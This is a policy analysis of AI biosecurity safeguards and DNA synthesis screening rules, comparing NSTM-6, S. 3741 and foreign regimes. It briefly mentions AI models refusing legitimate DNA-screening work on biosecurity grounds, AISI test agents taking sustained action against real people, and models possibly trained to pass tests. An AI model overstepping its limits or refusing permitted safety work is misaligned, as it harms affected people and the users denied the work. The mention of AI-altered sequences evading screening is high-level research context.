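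The field also depends heavily on a few organisations. SecureBio tests models for developers, wrote the virology test whose results several of them report, and produced BioTIER. According to SecureBio (2026), the European Commission's AI Office has chosen it to develop biological tests as part of a consortium, and CAISI in the United States had already awarded it a similar contract. This reliance is understandable because few people have the necessary skills, but a blind spot in SecureBio's tests could affect both company reports and government assessments.

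Government institutes can also lose control of dangerous tests, as a case outside biology shows. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and by October had tightened its security enough to resume most work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Officials also need clear procedures. According to SecureBio, the US government had no established way to respond when it worried that people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, so it improvised.

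A law could combine all three. Developers would run shared tests on every release, an outside firm would repeat some of them with questions the developer hasn't seen, and a government institute would do the most sensitive work. Having the regulator choose the firm and bill the developer would help, because a firm that needs repeat business from developers has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers but let developers hire them.

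The law would also have to specify who sees the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* explains that detailed reports help other researchers check a test but can also draw attackers' attention to what a model can do. The company could give the regulator the full report and publish only the scores, the test conditions and a description of what it left out.

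### Is measurement too immature for a mandate?

Opponents of a mandate can argue that nobody knows how to set a fair pass mark. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 taxonomy of safeguards calls measuring their resilience "an active research area". A pass mark fixed in law today might prove wrong, or become too easy to meet within a year. Companies might also train their models to pass the test, or pass it by having the models refuse to help honest biologists.

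These problems call for care with pass marks but don't justify doing nothing. In 2025 Epoch AI concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 safeguards, because the tests could not rule the danger out either. Companies would also have little reason to improve measurement if its weakness always counted against regulation.

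A law can instead standardize test methods and reporting first and set passing scores later. It could require every covered developer to use the same question sets, record how much expert effort it took to defeat its safeguards, and repeat the tests on a schedule. NIST's tests of DNA screening software are a partial precedent. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for setting minimum requirements, which would probably be long enough to agree on a reporting format but not to find out which scores correspond to an acceptable risk.

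Until the regulator adopts pass marks, this approach would let a company lawfully release a model whose safeguards stopped very little, as long as it published that fact. Bad publicity might worry a company with large business customers, but it would matter less to a developer that gives its models away. Attackers could also use the published scores to find the models that refuse least. The regulator might never adopt pass marks, since industry could keep saying that the science was not ready. Legislators could reduce this last risk by setting a deadline for the regulator to adopt pass marks or explain publicly why it has not.

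The immaturity of safeguard testing is a much weaker argument against a low legal minimum than against a demanding standard. Experts may disagree for years about how many hours a safeguard should withstand a skilled attack, but they can much more easily agree that it is unacceptable for a highly capable model to answer nearly every dangerous question it is asked directly. Such a minimum need not make a model much less useful to honest users. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points, its answer rate for harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. A law could require a similar minimum now for models that companies run on their own computers. It would stop some novices who ask dangerous questions directly, though it would do little against skilled attackers or modified open-weight models.

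## DNA order screening as a voluntary practice

A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer got help from a closed model, a modified open-weight model or no AI at all. By contrast, a safeguard on one AI model does not stop an attacker who switches to another.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of control, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and finds none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order shows what the customer wants and who they are. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make, so only about 200 companies sell it. But someone who already has a live pathogen may not need to order its genes, and IFP considers live pathogens a comparably important point of control.

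### What happens to an order

Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 suppliers and related organisations for *Screening State of Play* and found that most DNA orders go through similar screening steps, although no two companies seemed to carry them out in exactly the same way.

The supplier checks the researcher's identity and institution, and searches government sanctions lists for the name. Software compares the order with databases of known sequences. Under the usual "best match" method, it flags the order if the closest match is a sequence of concern, meaning DNA or RNA that contributes to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

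The supplier would flag this order, and an employee would review it and ask why the researcher needs the gene. Relevant publications, a grant award or a biosafety approval would support the researcher's answer. The supplier would then ship the order or refuse it. Under US guidance, a supplier that is still suspicious should contact the FBI.

Reporting was the weakest step described in the interviews. Seven respondents knew they could contact the FBI, but only four were certain that their company's procedures required it. Many said they had never had an order worth reporting. Record keeping was much better. All but one respondent kept records for at least eight years, which could help investigators trace an order after an attack.

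### False alarms and missed matches

Many genes in a dangerous organism are harmless. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) explains that current screening defines hazards mainly by the organism they come from, so it flags some of these genes unnecessarily. Looking for shorter matches causes more false alarms, because a short stretch of DNA is more likely to occur in many organisms.

Even a low false alarm rate creates a lot of work when almost every customer is honest. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, two of them from attackers, and its software catches both but also flags 1% of the harmless orders. Staff would have to review about 1,000 orders to find the two from attackers, and they might well get used to approving every flagged order.

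Missed matches are harder to notice than false alarms, because staff who review flagged orders can correct false alarms, but nobody looks again at a dangerous order that the software has passed. To find missed matches, a supplier has to test its system with sequences that it knows should trigger a flag. Only seven of the organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed evaluated their screening regularly or at random.

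Even a careful supplier may not recognize a dangerous order if the customer divides it among several companies, since each sees only a part. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders across suppliers. More than twenty years later, IFP describes work on one as at an early stage. A clearinghouse would require suppliers to share information about their customers' orders, which often contain valuable commercial secrets.

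A database of known hazards may contain nothing similar to a new sequence. The supplier would then need to predict what the sequence does, and software cannot yet do this reliably enough for daily use.

### The industry protocol and the federal guidance

In 2002, scientists showed that they could make live poliovirus from commercially available DNA, without starting from a virus. Some suppliers began screening orders around this time. Many did not, and in 2006 the *Guardian* embarrassed the industry by ordering a small piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London house (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

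Companies disagreed over how much to spend on the problem. In 2009 two large suppliers proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a preselected list of hazards, which they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the proposal within months after criticism. That November, both joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol covers sequence and customer checks, records, refusal and reporting, and compliance with regulations. Members also promise to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.

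The US government issued its own screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In 2024 it published a framework that made screening a condition of funding.

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it |
| Shortest stretch to check, in DNA letters | 200 | 50 | 200 at first, 50 from October 2026 |
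| Hazards | Sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins | Also harmful sequences from unregulated organisms | Harmful sequences from regulated agents, with efforts to add others from 2026 |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Records | 8 years | At least 3 years, or 8 if possible | At least 3 years |

The 2024 framework put the legal duty on the buyer. Suppliers certified their own compliance and could still sell unscreened DNA to private customers. Even so, the framework had some influence abroad. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

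The funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. In May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement did not appear until November 2026. Suppliers had known since 2010 roughly what the government wanted, but for most of those 18 months they did not know which rules would follow. The consortium's protocol continued to apply to its members throughout.

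### How many suppliers screen, and how well

When the consortium was founded, its five members made 80% of all synthesized genes, according to the trade publication GEN. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026) says that members now represent a majority of global commercial capacity. These figures measure the market share of companies that have promised to screen. The share of companies that have made that promise matters more, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

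IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030. In its model, screening does little good until more than half of suppliers do it, but it can work without covering all of them. An attacker who cannot tell which suppliers screen has to risk being reported. IFP therefore opposes public lists of the companies that screen, even though such lists would reward those companies.

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this argument depends on reporting. Suppose that an attacker needs one order, picks suppliers at random and keeps trying. Let *q* be the chance that screening blocks an attempt, and *r* the chance that a blocked attempt ends the plot because the police intervene or the attacker gives up. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is

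$$S = \frac{1-q}{1-q(1-r)}$$

If 80% of suppliers screen and they catch 90% of dangerous orders, the chance of catching a dangerous order, *q*, is 0.72. If caught orders are never reported, *r* is zero and an attacker who keeps trying always succeeds eventually. If *r* is 0.5, the attacker's chance of success falls to 44%, or to 78% if only 40% of suppliers screen. The uncertainty about reporting to the FBI that came up in the interviews is therefore a serious weakness, even among companies with good software.

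Outside tests have given poor results. In October 2023, with FBI approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders with 38 suppliers for DNA from a regulated pandemic virus, on behalf of a customer with no legitimate need for it. Thirty-six shipped DNA, Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. Neither the researchers nor the suppliers broke the law.

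The test predates the 2024 framework, and other specialists have disputed its method. But IFP reports that several unpublished studies involving industry and government also found screening inadequate. Later tests found that some suppliers that claimed to screen did so badly. The testers have good reasons for secrecy, since full results would show attackers which companies to approach, but outsiders therefore have to take the findings partly on trust. Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote the IFP report, also campaigns for mandatory screening and has funded some of the testing.

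The interviews give a more favourable picture, probably because of who agreed to talk. Kane and Parker contacted 56 organisations, and 14 of the 18 that took part were consortium members. They warn that practice across the industry may be much less rigorous than what participants described.

#### AI-redesigned sequences

AI can also make screening software less reliable. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether DNA suppliers' software would recognize hazardous proteins that AI design tools had altered. They generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and the software did not consistently detect them.

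Before publishing, the team worked with suppliers and software makers to update the screening software. In later tests, the updated software missed only about 3% of the problematic sequences. The study was done on computers, so it did not show that the altered proteins would work. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins and found that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the updated software.

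A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested the four updated tools on shorter pieces of the altered sequences. Two could still reliably recognize pieces as short as 50 DNA letters. Of the other two, one missed too many hazards and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. At 50 letters, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Two suppliers could therefore offer quite different protection even if both say they use AI-resistant screening.

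The industry fixed this problem without a law and before any known exploitation. The researchers still expect screening software that relies on similarity to known hazards to become less effective as design tools improve. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also raised concerns about evading DNA screening, which is another reason to keep testing it.

### Why suppliers asked for regulation

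*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya et al., 2026) cites estimates of £0.10 per gene-length order for checking the sequence and £0.95 for checking the customer. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the two checks together add at most about 2% to the cost.

Flagged orders cost much more to screen than the average order, with the customer check alone costing about £73 per flagged order. A supplier could easily spend more on checking a small order than it earns from the sale. As the price of DNA falls, the staff time for these checks also makes up a growing share of the supplier's costs.

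AI may reduce the cost of screening customers. In a trial with 41 customer profiles, Acelas and colleagues found that the best AI model was right 90.2% of the time about whether to raise a concern, compared with 89.0% for human experts. The cost of an initial review fell from $14.04 to $1.18, including a person's time to make the final decision. Neither figure includes later correspondence with the customer, which may partly explain why both are lower than the £73 estimate. The researchers excluded several OpenAI and Anthropic models because they often refused the work on biosecurity grounds, even though the screening is itself a safeguard against biological misuse.

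Suppliers that screen pay these costs and sometimes turn down sales, while most of the benefit goes to the public. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and investigators might struggle to trace such a weapon to the DNA's supplier. In the earlier model of the competitive problem, *h*, the developer's own loss from dropping a safeguard, would be close to zero for a DNA supplier. Since there is also no penalty, even a small cost can be enough to make a company skip screening.

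Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He points out that suppliers who skip screening may win the order, and he wants Congress to impose a national standard with audits and penalties. By 2024, according to Esvelt, the consortium had asked Congress to regulate the industry.

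These requests are partly self-interested. A mandate would make competitors take on costs that established suppliers already bear, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the policy's risks. But if the rule requires only a cheap and useful check, the public also benefits when careless competitors have to pay for it. Governments face a similar problem when their companies compete with foreign ones. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) suggests that free, automated screening could persuade countries that have hesitated to require screening because it would put their own companies at a disadvantage.

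### What the record suggests for AI developers' pledges

Voluntary DNA screening showed that companies could check orders on an industrial scale and still make money, and it gave legislators a working procedure to copy. But after 17 years of a shared protocol, too many suppliers still screened badly or not at all. AI pledges have followed a similar pattern so far, since far fewer developers have published safety policies than signed the Seoul commitments.

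Members of the DNA consortium also applied their common protocol differently, and some suppliers that certified their own compliance did badly in tests. The Frontier Model Forum's shared vocabulary is unlikely to produce equal safeguards by itself. Laws such as SB 53, which require a company to follow its own framework, probably need outside testing as well.

If some DNA suppliers will not pay about £1 per order for screening, AI developers may be even less willing to keep safeguards that use a lot of computing power and annoy customers. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and they are rich and closely watched. Reputation probably influences OpenAI or Anthropic more than a small DNA supplier, which can neglect screening for years without a journalist noticing.

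Because DNA is a physical product, the supplier can hold an order until it is satisfied that the order is legitimate, and every attempt costs the attacker money and leaves a record with a delivery address. Someone trying to get past an AI model's safeguards can rephrase a question dozens of times in an hour, and someone with an open-weight model does not need to ask a company. Partial coverage may therefore deter DNA buyers much more than it deters AI users.

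DNA suppliers also have a clearer idea than AI developers of what to look for. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that the main US list of regulated agents contains 63 pathogens and toxins. Specialists still argue over which of these agents' genes are dangerous, but a regulator can test whether screening software flags a known sequence. AI developers have no comparable list of dangerous conversations, which makes it harder to set a pass mark for their safeguards.

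This advantage will shrink if AI produces working sequences that don't resemble any on the list. Suppliers would then have to judge what an unfamiliar sequence could do and why a customer wants it, much as AI developers already have to judge ambiguous questions from strangers.

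## Government standards for DNA order screening

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), under which the government will soon test whether suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA bought with federal money. The policy replaces the 2024 framework, under which suppliers certified their own screening, and adds heavier penalties. Like the framework, it is a condition of federal funding, so it binds researchers who accept that funding and affects suppliers only if they want those researchers as customers.

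NSTM-6 follows from Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline by 15 months. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding, which includes an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. NSTM-6 doesn't cover that research.

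### How the policy works

A university laboratory with a federal life-sciences grant will have to buy its synthetic DNA and RNA, and any benchtop synthesizer, from an "Adherent Supplier". The same rule covers subrecipients, such as a smaller institution that receives part of the grant. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

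- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (DNA letters) through a screener that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A supplier can meet these requirements alone or jointly with another firm, which should help small companies that have no biosecurity staff. The 50-letter minimum was already due to take effect in October 2026 under the 2024 framework, but that framework required only three years of records.

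The reporting rules are also stronger. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they can't resolve. This should improve reporting, the weakest step according to Kane and Parker's interviews. But if screeners sent the FBI every order their software flagged, there could be so many false alarms that agents might pay little attention to the few orders that mattered. NIST will standardise the reporting procedures, so a lot depends on how it defines an order worth reporting.

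The 2024 framework covered benchtop synthesizers only at the point of sale. NSTM-6 requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. NSTM-6 ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A recipient that violates NSTM-6 can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university that receives $400 million a year in federal research money could lose $2 billion over five years, more than twice the EU's maximum fine for an AI developer with a turnover of $30 billion. Officials would probably hesitate to impose such a penalty, since it would also stop much unrelated research, but university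 lawyers will take the possibility seriously. A supplier that screened badly would presumably lose its place on the list.

### NIST's tasks

NIST has to write the standards for screening and for verifying customers. It also has to maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. Finally, it has to red-team screeners and suppliers, which means trying to get past them as an attacker would.

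A common list is useful because suppliers disagree about what is dangerous. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) notes that suppliers and regulators use different hazard lists, minimum lengths and rules for investigating a match, so similar orders can get different results. The algorithm should help with unlisted sequences if NIST can make it accurate enough.

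Testing a supplier's screening software does not show how the supplier handles the orders that the software flags. Good software achieves little if an employee approves every flagged order without reading it, and only a realistic trial order would expose that.

Hopkins says NIST has spent several years developing ways to measure what screening tools can detect, and she thinks the work is mature enough to support wider requirements. She and her co-author warn that without such measurements, mandates risk becoming "compliance exercises without substantive security value".

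Giving all these tasks to one agency can make its mistakes harder to catch. If NIST overlooks a type of hazard when it writes the list, it may well overlook it again when it designs the tests, and every supplier will pass. Letting outside scientists write some of the tests would reduce this risk.

The government will phase in the policy on a tight schedule of 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. NIST needs a standard before it can verify a screener, and suppliers need a verified screener before they can qualify, so an early delay would push back the later steps. NSTM-6 makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If the money comes late, officials will have to postpone the deadline, as they did with the 2024 framework, or leave researchers with few qualified suppliers.

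### What the policy leaves out

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that specialists who spoke to *Science* mostly welcomed NSTM-6. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had a lot to do quickly without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt, whose team ran the 2023 test of 38 suppliers, said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but he and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out gaps.

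The largest gap is in orders from private customers. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes many will. This seems likely at large companies, since running two systems is inconvenient and screening costs little per order. But a supplier with only private customers has almost no reason to pay for screening. NSTM-6 says officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism to enforce this.

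The estimate that 25% of pathogen research lacks federal funding probably understates the problem, because someone planning an attack can avoid federal grants and look for a supplier that doesn't serve federally funded researchers.

Esvelt also worries about orders below 50 letters, because someone could buy short pieces from several companies. Lowering the minimum would be difficult because some screening tools already struggle at 50 letters. Looking for related orders across suppliers would probably be better. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have asked suppliers for ways to detect short sequences that could be joined into a dangerous one. Under NSTM-6, the FBI may notice that several orders belong together if screeners have flagged each of them, but orders too small to screen won't be flagged.

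Gronvall's main concern about equipment is the machines that laboratories already own. NSTM-6 applies to new synthesizers, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones. This gap should shrink as machines wear out, although an old one may be enough for an attacker. She also points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, and that the policy applies only in the United States. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate epidemics.

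A later president could also revise or drop the policy, just as Trump ordered officials to replace the Biden administration's framework. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for legislation partly to avoid such "policy whiplash". Companies have less reason to invest in screening if they think the requirement may not last.

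### The bills in Congress

Two bipartisan bills would require screening by law. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January 2026. The table compares S. 3741 with NSTM-6.

| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or sells machines that make it, to people in the United States |
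| Who writes the rules | NIST writes the technical standards | The Commerce Department, by regulation within a year, with technical help from NIST |
| Tests | NIST verifies screeners, and red-teams screeners and suppliers | Audits, including red-team tests at random intervals |
| Maximum penalty | Loss of funding and five years' ineligibility, mainly for buyers | $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for a company; a court can also order a supplier to stop |
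| Foreign suppliers | Only those that want federally funded customers | All that sell to buyers in the United States |
| Smallest order screened | 50 letters | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Records | At least eight years | No period set |
| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |

S. 3741 would close the gap for private buyers and address Esvelt's objection about split orders. Suppliers would need to be able to send information about suspicious sequences to a shared system that looks for related orders, without exposing customers' secrets. The bill would also reduce the burden on honest customers. Suppliers could offer faster reviews to institutions with a good record, and the Commerce Department would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. A supplier that failed a test would have a grace period to fix the problem.

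The bill has some gaps of its own, all of which Congress could easily fix. It does not mention reporting suspicious orders to the police, although the Commerce Department might add this in its regulations. It covers resellers of machines but apparently not resellers of DNA, because a DNA supplier must both make and sell its product to be covered. An American company that sold only to foreign customers would also be exempt. The clause that lets the Attorney General sue a supplier after its grace period cites a paragraph that the bill doesn't contain.

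It is less clear whether S. 3741 would replace NSTM-6. The bill would replace earlier federal guidelines that are "voluntary", and lawyers could dispute whether a funding condition is voluntary. If it isn't, universities might have to follow two sets of rules. S. 3741 would already require recipients of federal funds to buy from compliant suppliers, so it would be simpler to state in the bill that it replaces NSTM-6.

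Members introduced the newer House bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). This wording suggests that it too would cover more than federally funded buyers. NTI finds strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. Its preferred law would cover every supplier, DNA reseller and synthesizer manufacturer, including those selling to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

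Neither bill seems to have left committee. The American Institute of Physics's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on S. 3741 after its introduction. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress, so it does not appear to be counting on the annual defence bill, which legislators often use at the end of the year to pass stalled measures.

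A milder bill, H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has got further. House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* announced that the House had passed it. The bill would authorise NIST to conduct research and convene a consortium on screening standards, but no supplier would have to follow them. The committee's summary says that it strengthens biosecurity "without regulation". The bill could still be useful if it led to steadier funding for NIST's work. It also suggests that the now broad agreement on the danger does not guarantee agreement on mandatory rules. Hopkins's table of American policy actions on screening lists three federal actions between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, but many of the recent ones are reports, letters and bills that never became law.

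### The June 2026 letter and the burden on suppliers

On 3 June 2026, a large group of scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter asking legislators to make screening mandatory for DNA orders and for the equipment that makes DNA. The signatories included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the head of Microsoft AI. Leaders of American synthetic DNA companies also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

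AI companies were asking the government to regulate DNA suppliers, which invites the charge that they want another industry to deal with a danger that AI models have increased. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the rules in NSTM-6 place duties on suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. OpenAI has also supported California's AB 1864, which regulates DNA suppliers too.

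Screening mandates for DNA suppliers would shift the burden away from AI developers only if developers lost a duty they have now or escaped one they would otherwise get. Neither NSTM-6 nor S. 3741 removes any duty from developers, and the Californian and European rules still apply. Some of the letter's signatories have also asked for rules on their own industry. In the same month as the letter, Anthropic proposed that governments make frontier developers test their models and reduce catastrophic risks, and OpenAI later backed independent assessors for the largest developers. DNA suppliers had been asking for regulation well before the letter. There is also good reason to make suppliers screen orders, because they can stop a dangerous one whichever AI model the customer used.

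The charge is more convincing when applied to the cost of keeping up with AI. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from NIST that AI might design dangerous sequences that current tools cannot detect. Each time design tools improve, screening firms have to update their software and NIST its tests, while the design tools' developers pay nothing towards either. Legislators could ask developers of the riskiest biological models to share test sequences with NIST before release or to contribute to the cost of testing, though S. 3741 would require neither.

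The letter could also weaken political pressure to regulate AI developers. Mandatory screening is cheap and popular, and legislators who had passed it might think they had done enough about biological risks. That would be a mistake, because screening does nothing about an attacker who already has a live pathogen. But this possibility is a poor reason to oppose screening, which would be useful even if Congress never passed a law on AI.

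### Rules in Britain, Europe and New Zealand

Other governments besides the United States are working on standards for DNA order screening. The table is based on Hopkins and Zakaria and colleagues, who described the state of these standards in 2026.

| | Measure | Who must screen | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | None |
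| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states; fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, stalled | Private suppliers, once a regulator has written the detailed rules | Approval and oversight of suppliers, and offences for failing to comply |

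British guidance covers most of the same topics as the voluntary American guidance of 2023, including customer checks and benchtop machines. Unlike the United States, Britain has not made screening a condition of research funding, so a British supplier can ignore the guidance without losing grant-funded customers at home.

The EU's proposal is the most demanding. It would require reporting of suspicious transactions and built-in screening in benchtop machines. Its fines rise with revenue, so they would affect large companies much more than the fines in S. 3741 would. For a supplier with revenue of $300 million, the maximum fine would be $15 million in the EU, 20 times the American bill's $750,000. The two maximums are equal at revenue of $15 million, and below that the American maximum is higher.

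New Zealand's bill would have made DNA order screening mandatory in a small market, but the screening rules are part of a wider reform of gene technology, and disagreement over genetically modified organisms has held up the whole bill. This is a reason for other legislatures to put screening rules in a separate bill.

Most other countries have no rule on screening. Zakaria and colleagues cite data from IBBIS, a Geneva-based biosecurity organisation, which found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Others may screen without disclosing it, so the real share could be well above 10%. But researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS that the suppliers they used did little or no screening. China and India have no national screening policy, according to Hopkins, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say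 they follow its protocol.

American rules can influence some of these suppliers. Hopkins estimates that buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and that a rule covering the whole American market might reduce the risk from about half of all orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. This depends on suppliers applying the same checks everywhere. A foreign company could screen only its American orders, which would not hinder an attacker abroad.

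### Who should write the standard

Industry wrote the first standards. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, before the government had issued any guidance, according to Epstein and colleagues. Suppliers know which checks are practical and which produce useless alarms, so a standard written without them would probably be worse. But their ability to supervise themselves is limited. In Esvelt's test, 12 of the 13 consortium members that received an order shipped the DNA, Zakaria and colleagues report. Large suppliers also have an interest in rules that are expensive for small ones to follow.

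The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first globally negotiated screening standard, ISO 20688-2, in 2024. A supplier could use a single certificate in several countries, which particularly helps companies confused by the various national rules. But ISO cannot make any country adopt its standard, and it needs agreement among many national bodies to change anything. The standard also covers only longer pieces of DNA. A companion standard covers the production of pieces up to about 250 letters, but Zakaria and colleagues mention screening provisions only in the standard for longer pieces. A supplier could therefore meet the ISO standard and apparently still fall short of the American minimum of 50 letters.

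Only a legislature can make private suppliers screen orders and keep that duty in place when the government changes, but it is badly suited to deciding which genes are dangerous. S. 3741 sensibly would have Congress decide who must screen and what happens if they don't, and have the Commerce Department and NIST decide how screening is done. NIST also runs the American group that contributes to the ISO committee, so it could try to align the two standards.

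Deciding how strict the standard should be is harder. Zakaria and colleagues would rather raise the minimum gradually, because they fear that governments will make the most advanced methods an entry requirement and that suppliers in poorer countries will then give up. A supplier that leaves the American market because it can't afford the latest software may also stop doing the basic checks it could afford. NIST could phase in the standard by requiring basic screening at once and setting a later deadline for detecting sequences that AI has altered.

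### How often the standard should change

AI design tools improve within months, while NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years. NTI would prefer a review every two years, the longest interval S. 3741 allows. The right interval depends on which part of the standard is changing.

Basic duties, such as keeping records and checking customers, can stay the same for years, which helps suppliers. Passing scores for screening software need more frequent revision because software improves and attackers gain better tools. The list of hazards should change as soon as scientists identify a new one. S. 3741 would let the Commerce Department quickly add a sequence on a provisional basis, possibly with help from software that scans new research, and review it properly later. This is a good arrangement because a missing entry could let a dangerous order through, while a mistaken one would annoy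 some customers for a few months.

Frequent updates used to be harder because every supplier had to install them. Under NSTM-6, orders go through verified screeners, so NIST can send a new list to a limited number of screening organisations instead of hundreds of DNA companies. The update would also cover connected benchtop machines, since a screener must approve each job. Offline machines would presumably get it later.

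A statute that refers to a particular document can go out of date quickly. California's AB 1864, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, requires suppliers to follow the federal framework of September 2024. The White House replaced that framework with NSTM-6 in November. Unless California treats NSTM-6 as the framework's successor, suppliers may have to follow a document that the federal government has abandoned. American legislators can avoid this problem by naming the agency responsible and letting it update the standard, as ARI recommended in 2025.

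After NIST adds a hazard to the list, investigators could recheck old orders for it if the supplier's records include the sequences it sold. Eight years of records are much more useful for this than three, though neither NSTM-6 nor S. 3741 appears to require such checks.

### What to keep secret

The government should publish most of a screening standard so that suppliers know their duties, researchers know why an order is taking so long, and legislators know whether the system works. Much of the hazard list is already public because the regulations on dangerous pathogens name the organisms.

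Secrecy is more useful for entries that aren't obvious, because a list explaining which little-known genes make a pathogen more dangerous could help an attacker as well as a supplier. NIST should also keep its test sequences secret, since a company that knew them could prepare its software to recognise them and little else. S. 3741 would let the public recommend additions to the list through a confidential process and exempt customers' information from freedom-of-information requests.

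A secret list is hard to correct. Scientists cannot challenge entries they cannot see, and outsiders cannot tell whether NIST omitted something because a large supplier complained. A small group of independent scientists with access to the full list could check it regularly and publish their general conclusions.

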